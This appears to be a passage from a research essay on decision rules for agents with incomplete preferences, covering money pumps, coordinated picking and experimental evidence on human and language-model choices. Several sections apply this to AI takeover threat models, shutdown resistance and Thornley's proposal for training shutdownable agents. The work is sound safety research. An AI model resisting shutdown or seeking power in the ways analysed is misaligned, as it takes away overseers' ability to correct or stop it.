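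## Whether the rules still favour resources over a sequence of choices

The value of a resource depends entirely on how the agent will later use it. Extra savings raise the student's highest possible chance of a chosen career from 60% to 80%. If the student will spend them on pursuing law, however, they also cut the chance of a career in music from 20% to 10%. Under the utility function that values law at 0.25 and music at 0.75, the extra savings then reduce expected utility from 0.30 to 0.275.

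Whether a rule favours acquiring a resource can therefore depend on how the agent handles a series of choices. An agent that chooses step by step applies its decision rule at each choice to the options it then has. It may predict its later choices, but it cannot commit itself to different ones. An agent that follows a plan applies the rule once, to complete plans, and carries out the one it chose. With one utility function and one probability function, the two methods give equally good results. With a set of functions, the results can differ, and an agent choosing step by step may give up something that is valuable according to every function.

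### A cheaper offer that maximin refuses

Teddy Seidenfeld devised a sequential problem that brings out the difference, and Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, adapt it to compare several rules. It is the two-plan example again, with w as the probability of some event, so that A is a bet on the event, B is a bet against it, and R pays 0.4 either way. There is also a fair coin, which has no connection with the event. The agent must accept one of these offers:

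- *Safe payment:* pay 0.40 for R.
- *Mixed bet:* pay 0.40 for a bet that becomes A if the coin lands heads and B if it lands tails.
- *Early look:* pay 0.35 to see how the coin lands, then choose A, B or R.

| What the agent does | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe payment | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed bet | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Early look, then A on heads and B on tails | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Early look, then A either way | −0.10 | 0.40 |
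| Early look, then R either way | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The mixed bet is a fair coin toss between A and B, worth 0.50 before the fee whatever w is. An agent that took the early look and then chose A on heads and B on tails would hold the same bet for a fee 0.05 lower.

A maximin agent choosing step by step foresees that it would not do this. Whichever way the coin landed, it would take R, because A and B might each be worth as little as 0.25. The early look would therefore leave it with 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05. So it pays 0.40 for the mixed bet instead and gains 0.10, turning down free information and a further gain of 0.05.

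Before the toss, any value of w that makes one half of the mixed bet worse makes the other half better by the same amount. After the toss, only one half is left, so the agent guards against a low w if the coin landed heads and a high w if it landed tails, as though the event's probability depended on the coin.

The early look gives the agent more money and more options than the mixed bet. If the agent were going to maximise any one of its functions afterwards, that function would rank the early look higher. Under maximin, the agent refuses the early look because it will not maximise any single function afterwards. An agent that had already paid for the early look would pay up to 0.10 more for a device that bound it to A on heads and B on tails, which would raise the value of its position from 0.05 to 0.15. Minimax regret has the same problem, because it also selects R once the coin has landed.

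The agent may no longer refuse if the example changes slightly. If it could toss a second coin after seeing the first, maximin would rank a fresh toss between A and B, worth 0.5, above R. The agent would then accept the early look, provided it could not reconsider after the second toss. In the version that Kikuti and colleagues solve, the coin's chance of heads lies anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5. The mixed bet may then be worth only 0.45 before the fee, so it ties with the early look at 0.05 and maximin permits either. Kikuti and colleagues call the rule's behaviour "somewhat strange", since it rejects A and B separately after the toss but accepts a combination of them before it.

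Every E-admissible plan begins with the early look, because for any w the better bet leaves at least 0.15 after the fee. After the toss, E-admissibility permits both A and B but forbids R, because one of the two bets is worth at least 0.5 whatever w is. The agent can therefore carry out "A on heads, B on tails" without making a choice the rule forbids. Kikuti and colleagues note a general reason for this: if E-admissibility forbids a course of action at some later choice, no E-admissible plan for the whole problem contains it. Maximin, by contrast, can select a plan now and reject part of it later.

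Maximality does worse than E-admissibility here if the agent chooses step by step. It still permits R after the toss, so the agent could pay for the early look, take R, and end up with 0.05, which is less than the mixed bet is worth under every admissible utility function. Maximality forbids this sequence of choices if the agent applies the rule to whole plans.

Planning also stops maximin from refusing the early look, since "early look, then A on heads and B on tails" has the highest minimum value of any plan. The agent must then take a bet that maximin would reject if applied afresh at that point. Planning also takes more computation. Seidenfeld's problem has twelve plans, counting a mixed bet with heads and tails reversed. If the agent saw ten tosses before choosing among A, B and R, it could choose differently after each of 1,024 sequences, which makes 3 to the power of 1,024 plans. Kikuti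 and colleagues work backwards from the last choice for this reason.

### How a permissive rule can lose a bonus

E-admissibility and maximality can both still let an agent waste a resource. Suppose a student has a place at law school with a bursary, A+, worth w + 0.1. The student can exchange it for a place at the conservatoire, B, worth 1 − w, and can later exchange B for a place at law school without the bursary, A, worth w. Both rules permit each swap, but a student who makes both loses 0.1 by every admissible utility function.

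A series of trades like this is called a money pump, because a trader could keep what the agent gives up. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley traces this version to a 1997 suggestion by Ruth Chang and a later discussion by Johan Gustafsson. A student who picks at random whenever the rule permits two options has a one in four chance of ending up with A. Interval dominance permits exchanging A+ for A directly when the bonus is this small, without an intermediate trade.

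The rules that are less favourable to generic resources or to change are safer here. An agent using maximin or minimax regret keeps A+. An agent using Bewley's inertia rule refuses the first swap because at least one admissible utility function does not rank B above A+.

The rule never forces the student to lose the bursary, because it also permits them to keep what they have at each step. The case therefore does not show that having several admissible utility functions is a defect. But a student could follow the rule at every step and still lose money needlessly, so a rule for single choices is incomplete as a guide to a series of them.

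### Taking account of rejected options

To close this gap, Thornley proposes that an agent that has turned down an option X should not later choose anything it considers worse than X. Under this policy, the student who gave up A+ for B then refuses A, because A is worse than A+ under every admissible utility function.

Under Thornley's assumptions, the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences. He assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and now faces Y and Z, and the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X. The policy would make the agent act against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X. Both later options would be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned X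 down.

Sami Petersen's rule, dynamic strong maximality, applies a similar test to plans. At each point, the agent may follow a plan only if no plan still open to it is better and no plan it could have followed from an earlier point was better, judged from that earlier point. "Strong" refers to a further step that removes any option exactly as good as a rejected one, which makes no difference when a set of utility functions represents the preferences. Petersen shows that looking ahead with maximality alone does not always prevent avoidable losses, but that adding the test against earlier plans does, provided preferences stay the same.

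| Way of choosing | Where the student can end up |
|---|---|
| Interval dominance, maximality or E-admissibility, step by step | A+, B or A |
| Thornley's policy | A+ or B |
| Petersen's rule | A+ or B |
| Maximin, minimax regret or inertia, step by step | A+ |

Both remedies permit the student to exchange the bursary for B, just as maximality would if A, A+ and B were all on one menu. They rule out losing the bursary and getting nothing in return.

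The remedies can differ when a choice involves risk. Suppose the student can give up A+ for an audition with an 80% chance of a place at the conservatoire, knowing that A will be the only place left if it goes badly. The audition is worth 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.2 × w, which is better than A+ at w = 0.25 and worse at w = 0.75, so the student may take it. If it goes badly, the student must choose between A and no place at all. Both are worse than A+, so Thornley's policy, read literally, forbids both. Petersen's rule compares A+ with the whole plan "audition, then law if that fails". A+ was not better than that plan by every utility function, so the student may carry out the plan. Thornley's policy needs either a similar reading or an exception for cases where it would forbid every option.

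Both remedies can give bad guidance when the agent's values change. If a term at the conservatoire settles the student's values at w = 0.75, A is now worth 0.75 and B only 0.25. A student who refused A because they had once turned down A+ would be following a policy that conflicts with their current values. The remedies make sense only while the student's values remain as unsettled as they were, or if the original plan allowed for the change.

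Gustafsson objects that it is irrational for a preference between two options to depend on what has happened in the past. Two students at the conservatoire might have the same values and both be able to exchange their places for A, yet only the one who once turned down A+ must refuse. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that this does not matter to someone designing an artificial agent, because it is certainly possible to make a plan and stick to it. The objection seems weaker than it sounds for people too. The student who refuses A need not prefer B to A. The decision rule permits either, and a student who has to choose between them somehow may as well choose in a way that prevents waste.

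### The pressure towards complete preferences

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences will see a benefit in making them more complete. *What's hard about the shutdown problem* revisits their argument, and a participant in the discussion there illustrates it with a lottery.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of ending up with A+, a 40% chance of A, and a 50% chance of B. It may get chances to exchange A for B or B for A+. Neither swap is better by every admissible function, so an agent that accepts only unanimous improvements refuses both. But it could commit in advance to accepting some of each, moving 30 percentage points of probability from A to B and 30 from B to A+. The chance of B stays at 50%, the chance of A+ rises to 40%, and the chance of A falls to 10%. The agent gains 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 by every admissible function.

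Once committed, the agent exchanges A for B and B for A+, as if it ranked B between A and A+. In the two-plan example, only functions with w between 0.45 and 0.5 rank the three in this order. The agent started with w ranging from 0.25 to 0.75, but in these swaps it behaves as if the range were much narrower. Petersen calls this narrowing "trammelling".

Thornley replies that the argument assumes a short-sighted veto. The agent refuses any swap that at least one of its utility functions ranks as a loss, and it considers swaps one at a time without a plan. This is Bewley's inertia rule applied to each offer in isolation. An agent that compared whole plans would see the gain of 0.03 at the outset and choose a plan that included it, without needing to alter its preferences first.

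This answers the claim that incomplete preferences leave an agent worse off. But *What's hard about the shutdown problem* adds that a different decision rule is not automatically enough, because predicting an agent depends on the preferences one could infer from its behaviour. The planning agent gets its 0.03 by making the same swaps that an agent with more complete preferences would make.

The earlier results on random mixtures suggest that this is not a coincidence. If an agent can randomise among its plans, and its set of utility functions is closed and convex, maximality permits only E-admissible plans. A single utility function could therefore explain everything the agent does under whichever plan it picks. That function need not be in the middle of the agent's range. For example, the agent could adopt a plan that is best at w = 0.75, under which it accepts swaps from B to A+ and refuses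 swaps from A to B. In the discussion, Thornley accepts that agents which stick to plans act in money pumps as if they had completed their preferences.

Petersen stresses the difference between what an agent is permitted to do and what it happens to do. A single utility function can fit one of the agent's choices and still fail to predict the next. Suppose the agent chooses B from a menu of A, A+ and B. An observer might explain this with a utility function that ranks A+ and B equally. The agent should then always choose B+, a slightly improved B, over A+. But when it faces a new choice between A+ and B+, its rule still permits both. In the discussion of *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Petersen says that there will always be several options among which the rule does not dictate a choice.

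How much this helps depends on how many choices the agent has yet to settle. An agent that makes one plan for every situation it can foresee has already decided what it would do if offered A+ and B+. It is effectively an expected-utility maximiser with a utility function picked arbitrarily from the set. An agent that treats each new problem separately can keep choosing differently, but it may miss gains that only a wider plan would capture.

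Unforeseen offers can also narrow an agent's behaviour. If it chose B over A+ and is then unexpectedly offered A, Petersen's extended rule makes it refuse, as though it preferred B to A. Petersen proves a limit on this narrowing for agents whose options fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. The choice among the best members of each class then always stays open. The two-plan example does not meet this condition, because a bonus of 0.6 would make law better than both A and B by every function, even though the agent cannot rank A against B. The limit therefore applies only to agents whose indecision no bonus could overcome. This excludes most people torn between two careers, since they would choose one if it paid enough.

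### What complete preferences would change

If the agent's weight settles at a single value, every verdict of "permitted" becomes "required" or "forbidden", apart from exact ties.

| Choice | Maximality, w from 0.25 to 0.75 | Only w = 0.47 | Only w = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R at 0.4, with A and B available | Permits R | Forbids R | Forbids R |
| R at 0.6, with A and B available | Permits R | Requires R | Forbids R |
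| R at 0.8, with A and B available | Requires R | Requires R | Requires R |
| A+ with a bonus of 0.1, or B | Permits A+ | Requires A+ | Forbids A+ |

Completion does not in itself favour generic resources. An agent with one weight takes R only if R is worth more than the better plan, whose value is between 0.5 and 0.75 depending on the weight. If R is worth 0.6, an agent with balanced values takes it, but an agent that strongly favours one side does not.

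Small gains can matter more after completion. Under maximality, only a bonus above 0.5 could decide between law and music, but if w settles at 0.47, a bonus on law of just over 0.06 is enough. Much less money will therefore sway an agent whose plans are nearly tied than when its values were unsettled.

Knowing that an agent has complete preferences also doesn't tell us which resources it will want. Alexander Turner and colleagues argue from what most rearrangements of an agent's value function would favour, and Thorstad makes the related objection that this reveals little about how the agent itself will behave. In the table, R at 0.6 is required at one weight and forbidden at another, so we would need to know the agent's actual weight to predict its choice.

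An agent can also keep some of its preferences incomplete and still pursue resources. Thornley proposes training AI systems to have no preference between "trajectories" of different lengths, meaning possible histories in which the system runs for different amounts of time before someone shuts it down. The aim is that the system should not pay to influence when this happens. In Thornley's example, a system that cares only about paperclips can allow or resist a shutdown:

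| Action | If it runs for one step | If it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

A system that simply maximised expected paperclips would resist the shutdown, but one trained in Thornley's way would allow it, because for any given length of run it makes one more paperclip by allowing the shutdown than by resisting.

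The same system could still invest. Suppose it can give up one paperclip now to build a machine that makes three more at the next step. Thornley describes such agents as acting as if certain that they cannot affect when they will be shut down. If the system puts the chance of reaching the next step at q, the machine is worth 3q − 1 paperclips, so it builds the machine whenever q is above one third. Its incomplete preferences stop it from giving up paperclips to run longer, but don't discourage it from acquiring equipment. The example also depends on resistance using up a paperclip, and a participant in the discussion of Thornley's approach worries that the system may sometimes be able to resist without giving anything up, for instance if it has idle moments.

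### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

The dispute matters for predictions about AI because of the following argument. An agent that does not behave like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow strategies that are worse, by everything it cares about, than others available to it. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid such strategies, so they will behave like expected-utility maximisers. Many writers add that they will also tend to seek power and resources.

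Thornley denies that any theorem establishes the first step. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage establish which preferences a utility function can represent, and are not about exploitation. The complete class theorem, which concerns policies that no other policy beats, does address such losses, but it assumes completeness. *There are no coherence theorems* finds the same gap in Omohundro's derivation of expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume that preferences are complete, so if the pump for completeness fails, the others rest on an unsupported assumption. Thornley lists a 2023 paper by Adam Bales on expected utility and advanced AI among the works that question whether agents would complete their preferences to protect themselves.

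These criticisms are right about the argument as it stands. An agent with several admissible utility functions can avoid every foreseeable loss, either by keeping track of what it has turned down or by following a plan. But the criticisms show less than they might seem to, since an agent that plans for everything it foresees will act as if it had some single utility function. The argument cannot show which one. Avoiding exploitation therefore gives us reason to expect that an advanced system will not throw away a bonus, but not that it will take a generic resource worth 0.6 instead of a specialised plan.

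An experiment could settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could offer many fresh copies of a system the same two swaps, from A+ to B and then from B to A, and tell each copy about both in advance. If some copies end with A, the system is choosing step by step and losing resources. If they all end with A+ or B, researchers could add a small bonus to B, making it B+, and repeat the series. If every copy then chooses B+, the system was close to indifferent between A+ and B, as a single utility function would predict. If some still choose A+, the system has avoided the loss without completing its preferences.

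A longer test would offer the system swaps in both directions at random and check whether its choices gradually settle into one ranking. Thornley reports that he and his colleagues have trained simple agents to choose at random between runs of different lengths, by lowering the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. The agents could not remember their earlier choices during training. It is harder to say whether the indecision would survive in a system that remembers its past trades and plans future ones. Both remedies rely on memory and planning, which also allow an agent to settle on a single ranking.

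## What an agent does when acquiring resources is only permitted

When a rule permits taking a resource without requiring it, the rule and the agent's utility functions are not enough to predict what the agent will do. In the two-plan example, where plan A is worth w and plan B is worth 1 − w, maximality and E-admissibility permit all three options when the resource R is worth 0.6. The agent might choose among them at random, follow a habit, apply a second rule such as maximin, or act on one utility function it selected in advance.

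### Four ways of picking

Suppose the agent will face ten separate choices, five between plan A and R and five between plan B and R. As before, w ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. Whether R is worth 0.4 or 0.6, maximality and E-admissibility permit both options in every choice.

| How the agent picks | Times it takes R (r = 0.4) | Total value | Times it takes R (r = 0.6) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
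| Tosses a coin each time | 5 on average | 4.5 | 5 on average | 5.5 |
| Habit of following plans | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Habit of taking resources | 10 | 4.0 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Maximin as a second rule | 10 | 4.0 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Follows the function with w = 0.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Follows the function with w = 0.3 | 5 | 3.25 to 5.75 | 5 | 4.25 to 6.75 |

Each of the first five rows has the same total under every admissible function, because A and B come up equally often. In the last row, the agent takes R instead of A but prefers B to R, so the total depends on which function we use.

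The same permissive rule therefore lets an agent take the resource every time or never. But when r is 0.4, every function gives tossing a coin a lower value than always following the plans, and when r is 0.6, a lower value than always taking R. An agent that follows any single function takes R at most half the time when r is 0.4 and at least half the time when r is 0.6.

*Choosing from a point of view* (Pettigrew 2025) gives an example with bets. One bookmaker sells a bet that pays £3 if a tennis player wins her match, and another sells a bet that pays £3 if she loses. Each costs £1. If the agent's probability that she will win ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, either bet might lose money on average, so maximality permits declining each one. But buying both guarantees a profit of £1, which an agent that declines both misses.

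### When a rule judges its own picks

A picking strategy specifies which option the agent would pick from each menu it might face. An agent that is unsure which menu it will face can compare picking strategies by their expected utility and apply its decision rule to that comparison.

Assuming that agents pick at random among permitted options, *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* found that E-admissibility and maximin, like maximality and interval dominance, would reject themselves. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) argued that results of this kind count against such rules. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) let the agent choose how it will pick, and so judge the permissive rules less harshly. They conclude that E-admissibility and maximality often forbid picking at random but always leave some acceptable way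 of picking.

Their result for E-admissibility assumes that the agent learns nothing about the state of the world from which menu it faces. The rule then permits a picking strategy exactly when a single probability function in the agent's set makes every pick best, ignoring menus the agent is certain not to face. The result covers both an agent that picks by tossing a coin and one that doesn't know what it will pick.

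Maximality is more lenient than E-admissibility, but Pettigrew and colleagues show that the two rules give the same verdict if the agent has precise probabilities for the menus it might face and is certain that no function will rank two options as tied for best. In the example with ten choices, maximality forbids tossing a coin even without that certainty about ties, because a fixed habit does better according to every admissible utility function.

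The mix of menus matters, though. If plan A were the alternative in eight of the ten choices and r were 0.4, the function with w = 0.25 would value always following the plans at only 3.5 and tossing a coin at 3.75. The agent would need a subtler strategy to do better than the coin according to every function. If the only menu it expected were A or R, the function with w = 0.4 would rank them equally, so E-admissibility would permit tossing a coin.

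Maximin fares worse. When r is 0.4, it requires R in all ten choices, for a total of 4.0. If the agent applied maximin to picking strategies instead, it would reject that strategy, because following the plans is worth 5.0 by every function. Pettigrew and colleagues find the same conflict in a version of Ellsberg's problem. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent has an even chance of facing either of these choices:

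- £10 if the ball is red, or £11 if it is black and £1 otherwise;
- £10 if the ball is black or yellow, or £1 if it is black and £11 otherwise.

Maximin picks the first option each time. Whatever the colour, those picks pay an average of £5 over the two choices, and the opposite picks pay an average of £6.

This argument against random picking is stronger if the agent really faces many choices, because the gains from coordination then accumulate and an agent that ignores them ends up with less by its own standards. An agent that will face only one of the menus has to coordinate with picks it would have made in situations that never arise, and Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge that one might doubt the value of this. They also ask how much an agent that coordinates in this way differs from someone who holds that rationality permits several precise probability functions and simply adopts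 one. The difference is that the coordinating agent still judges neither option to be better, even though it always picks the same one.

Based on this argument, we should expect a reflective agent with many choices ahead to either consistently take R or consistently refuse it in the same kind of choice, but we can't use the argument to predict which.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad distinguishes the claim that a resource is useful for many goals (Goal Realization) from the claim that many agents are likely to pursue it (Goal Pursuit). Permissive rules make this distinction precise. R at 0.6 is useful according to every admissible function, but an agent may still leave it. Thorstad adds a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue certain things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Many people pursue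 money, for example, but hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that arguments for Goal Realization do not establish it.

Having several goals may restrain an agent, as Thorstad argues, but with a set of utility functions this depends on how much weight each function gives to harm to people. Suppose seizing a resource would be worth 0.3 to the agent's other goals, and the harm counts for between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the function. The seizure is then worth between −0.2 and 0.2, so maximality permits it. Maximality forbids the seizure only if all the functions count the harm at more than 0.3, as they presumably would in Thorstad's example of robbing a bank. If they all count it at less than 0.3, maximality requires the seizure.

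A rule that permits acquiring resources without requiring it is therefore a weak safeguard, and this is the best reply to Thorstad. He examines Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, in which Carlsmith claims only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways. An agent that picks a harmful option 1% of the time when its rule permits it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 such choices. If many copies of a system are in use, one of them will probably pick a harmful option eventually.

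The reply is strongest when a single choice would be enough to cause the damage. If gaining dangerous power instead takes ten consecutive steps, an agent that tosses a coin at each step has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing them. An agent that follows one utility function throughout can complete the whole project if that function favours it. Coordinating choices across steps avoids waste but also makes sustained pursuit of power more likely.

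Thorstad also objects to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which are based on counting how many rearrangements of an agent's values favour keeping options open. He imagines replacing the state of being shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. Most rearrangements would then favour entering Dreamland. One could answer that a sophisticated agent would value all those states alike, but then we can no longer predict what it will do from the number of states.

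*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) partly answers the objection that such rearrangements are arbitrary. It considers a new situation from which a system cannot reach any state it met in training. Suppose the system values being shut down at 3 and another state at 2, and can revisit the other state often enough that its value counts 1.4 times. The system prefers shutdown, by 3 to 2.8. If we swap the two values, it prefers to avoid shutdown, by 4.2 to 2. Training never tested either state, so it did not favour the first set of values over the second.

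If we don't know which of the two functions a system has, this is a reason to worry. But if training makes both functions admissible for the system, maximality and E-admissibility permit it either to accept shutdown or to avoid it, and what it does again depends on how it picks between permitted options. Neither case shows that the system would take catastrophic steps to avoid shutdown.

### People who may put off choosing

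Experiments show what people do when they have to pick between options they may not rank. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) analysed the choices of 282 people in two experiments at the University of St Andrews. Each person saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. Some had to choose from every menu, while others could say "I'm not choosing now" for £1 in the first experiment and £0.50 in the second. One person in four won a headset from a randomly selected menu, after a final chance to choose from it. Changing an earlier choice at that point cost £4 or £6.

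Of the 128 people who had to choose every time, 57% made choices that fitted a single ranking, with no reversals or cycles. Of the 154 who could defer, 71% were consistent in this sense, counting only the menus from which they chose. The difference was concentrated among people who scored high on a questionnaire about indecisiveness. In that group, 47% of those who had to choose were consistent, compared with 78% of those who could defer. Among the most decisive people, the figures were 70% and 72%.

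About a third of those who could defer did so at least once. The choices of 81% of these 54 people best fit a model with incomplete preferences, in which a person chooses only when one option is at least as good as all the others. One of them chose headset v from one menu and z from another, but deferred whenever both were available. But the model explained every decision for only 30% of those who deferred, and a complete ranking was the better explanation for 71% of everyone who could defer.

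People who had to choose were inconsistent, which suggests that they did not coordinate their picks, at least at first. Their odds of making an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each further menu. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that people were learning their own preferences, but people who began with no preference and gradually settled on a ranking would show the same pattern.

The deferrals also show that some people will give up money to avoid picking. In the second experiment, they received no new information before the final choice, so they paid only for time to think and the right to choose later without the larger fee. As an earlier calculation showed, paying to keep one's options open makes sense only if one's values might become settled in the meantime.

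Costa-Gomes and colleagues also describe an experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl that bears on random picking. People could choose a lottery with known chances, choose a bet with unknown chances, or let a randomising device decide. Half used the device more than once. In a follow-up, about half of these people always refused to pay a small amount to use it, as one would expect if they had no preference between the options. About a third were always willing to pay, which suggests they liked randomising for its own sake.

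In *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2022) tested whether the same person might welcome a larger menu in one case and avoid it in another, depending on whether it contained incomparable options and when the person could resolve the comparison. They found that attitudes did differ between menus and depended on the person's preferences over the options. This is evidence against a general policy of keeping options open, such as the one that follows from cautious deferral under Pejsachowicz and Toussaert's theorem.

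### Do language models' choices fit one utility function?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that a single utility function explained larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. Larger models were also less often indifferent, which the paper interprets as a sign that their preferences are becoming complete. But a decisive answer to a forced choice is weak evidence of completeness, because an agent whose preferences don't rank the two outcomes must also pick one.

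*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking for each of seven models in each of four areas: religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing, and at least 88.9% in every case. But the paper reports a gap between these fitted utilities and the models' behaviour, so a ranking that accurately predicts a model's stated choices may not predict what the model would work to obtain.

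A single utility function can also fit an agent's choices well when the agent has a set of them. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between plan A and a resource whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and tosses a coin whenever its functions disagree. The function in the middle will predict 95% of its choices if w ranges from 0.45 to 0.55, and 75% if w ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. If the agent always follows the middle function instead of tossing a coin, that function will predict every choice, however wide the range.

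Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for structure in the inconsistencies. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from lists of 50 items, varying the wording, order and labels. In some tasks the models chose the funnier joke or decided whom a runaway car should kill, and in others they judged which city was larger or which isotope had the longer half-life. In one case, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

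If a language model had one ranking and made independent random errors, such cycles should be rare and shallow. Chawla and colleagues rejected that explanation in nearly all cases. They could often predict new choices better by assuming that the language model draws one of several rankings for each comparison, especially for the car dilemmas and half-lives. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

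This resembles an agent that uses a different admissible function for each choice. Every choice is best by some admissible function, as E-admissibility requires, but the choices are not coordinated. However, OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of 4.86 rankings even for the factual task of ordering cities by population, which has only one correct answer. Several rankings can therefore reflect confusion instead of divided values, and Chawla and colleagues could not distinguish multiple rankings from errors that are correlated across items.

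Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found large and persistent inconsistencies in six models' numerical judgements about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay. No single utility function could faithfully summarise these judgements. They are about what a user wants, so they provide little evidence about the models' own values. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a "completeness index", but it measures only the probability that a model's answer is one of the options offered, so a model with many gaps in its preferences could still score perfectly.

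None of these tests shows a stable gap in a model's preferences. To show one, a researcher would have to improve one option slightly and find that the model still had no preference, as with the person choosing between bowling and two picnics.

### Training a system to pick at random

Thornley's shutdown proposal tries to create such a gap deliberately by training systems to choose at random between runs of different lengths. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. found that simple agents trained this way in grid worlds also learned to pursue their goals effectively in runs of each length.

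*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger agents and to language models. In new test environments, the trained agents pursued their goals 11% or 17% more effectively than ordinary ones, depending on the training algorithm. An early version also reported that training reduced the average probability that a language model would give something up to influence its shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for another. In October 2026, however, the team announced that the order of the options had partly caused some of the early language-model results. They reran the experiments on four models with the order randomised, and the updated summary reports that the models still chose at random between lengths and pursued their goals effectively in unfamiliar contexts.

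These results show that a system can pick at random in one respect and be effective in others, but not that it would keep picking at random if it could evaluate how it picks. If the gains from long and short runs varied between offers, the argument for coordination might give the system a reason to favour one length consistently, which the training is meant to prevent.

### What would tell the rules apart

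The evidence does not single out one rule. A complete ranking explains most people's choices of headsets, while incomplete preferences with deferral explain the choices of a minority. For several language models, drawing a new ranking for each choice fits better than a single noisy ranking. Neither result distinguishes maximality from E-admissibility. The language models chose between pairs, where the two rules always agree. The headset experiments had longer menus, but people could choose only one item, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues could not test decision models that permit more than one.

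*Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021) removes this second obstacle by letting people choose several gift-card bundles from each menu. But Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025) show in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* that a general test of whether choices fit an incomplete preference is computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations.

A targeted test could use the case where the rules disagree most. Researchers would look for two plans, A and B, and a resource, R, such that the agent sometimes takes R over A and sometimes takes R over B, but always prefers a fair coin toss between A and B to R. They would then offer A, B and R together, without the toss. As in the case with r = 0.4, E-admissibility would forbid R and maximality would permit it. The test doesn't require a common scale for the utility functions, but it assumes that under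 each function, the toss's utility is the average of the two plans' utilities.

The table shows how often an agent would take R in the two-plan example. The third row assumes that every w from 0.25 to 0.75 is equally likely.

| Rule and way of picking | A, B and R at 0.4 | A, B and R at 0.6 | A and R at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality, at random | One third | One third | Half |
| E-admissibility, at random | Never | One third | Half |
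| E-admissibility, a function drawn afresh each time | Never | 40% | 30% |
| Maximin | Always | Always | Always |
| Minimax regret | Always | Always | Never |
| One function, w = 0.5 | Never | Always | Never |

Researchers should randomise the order of the options, given what happened to the early results on shutdown. They should also present the whole series to the same person or the same copy of a system. If each copy made only one choice, a hundred copies that each followed their own fixed function would look the same as a hundred that each drew a function at random. To test whether an agent coordinates its choices when it can, researchers could tell it about the series in advance and compare its choices with those of an agent that isn't told.
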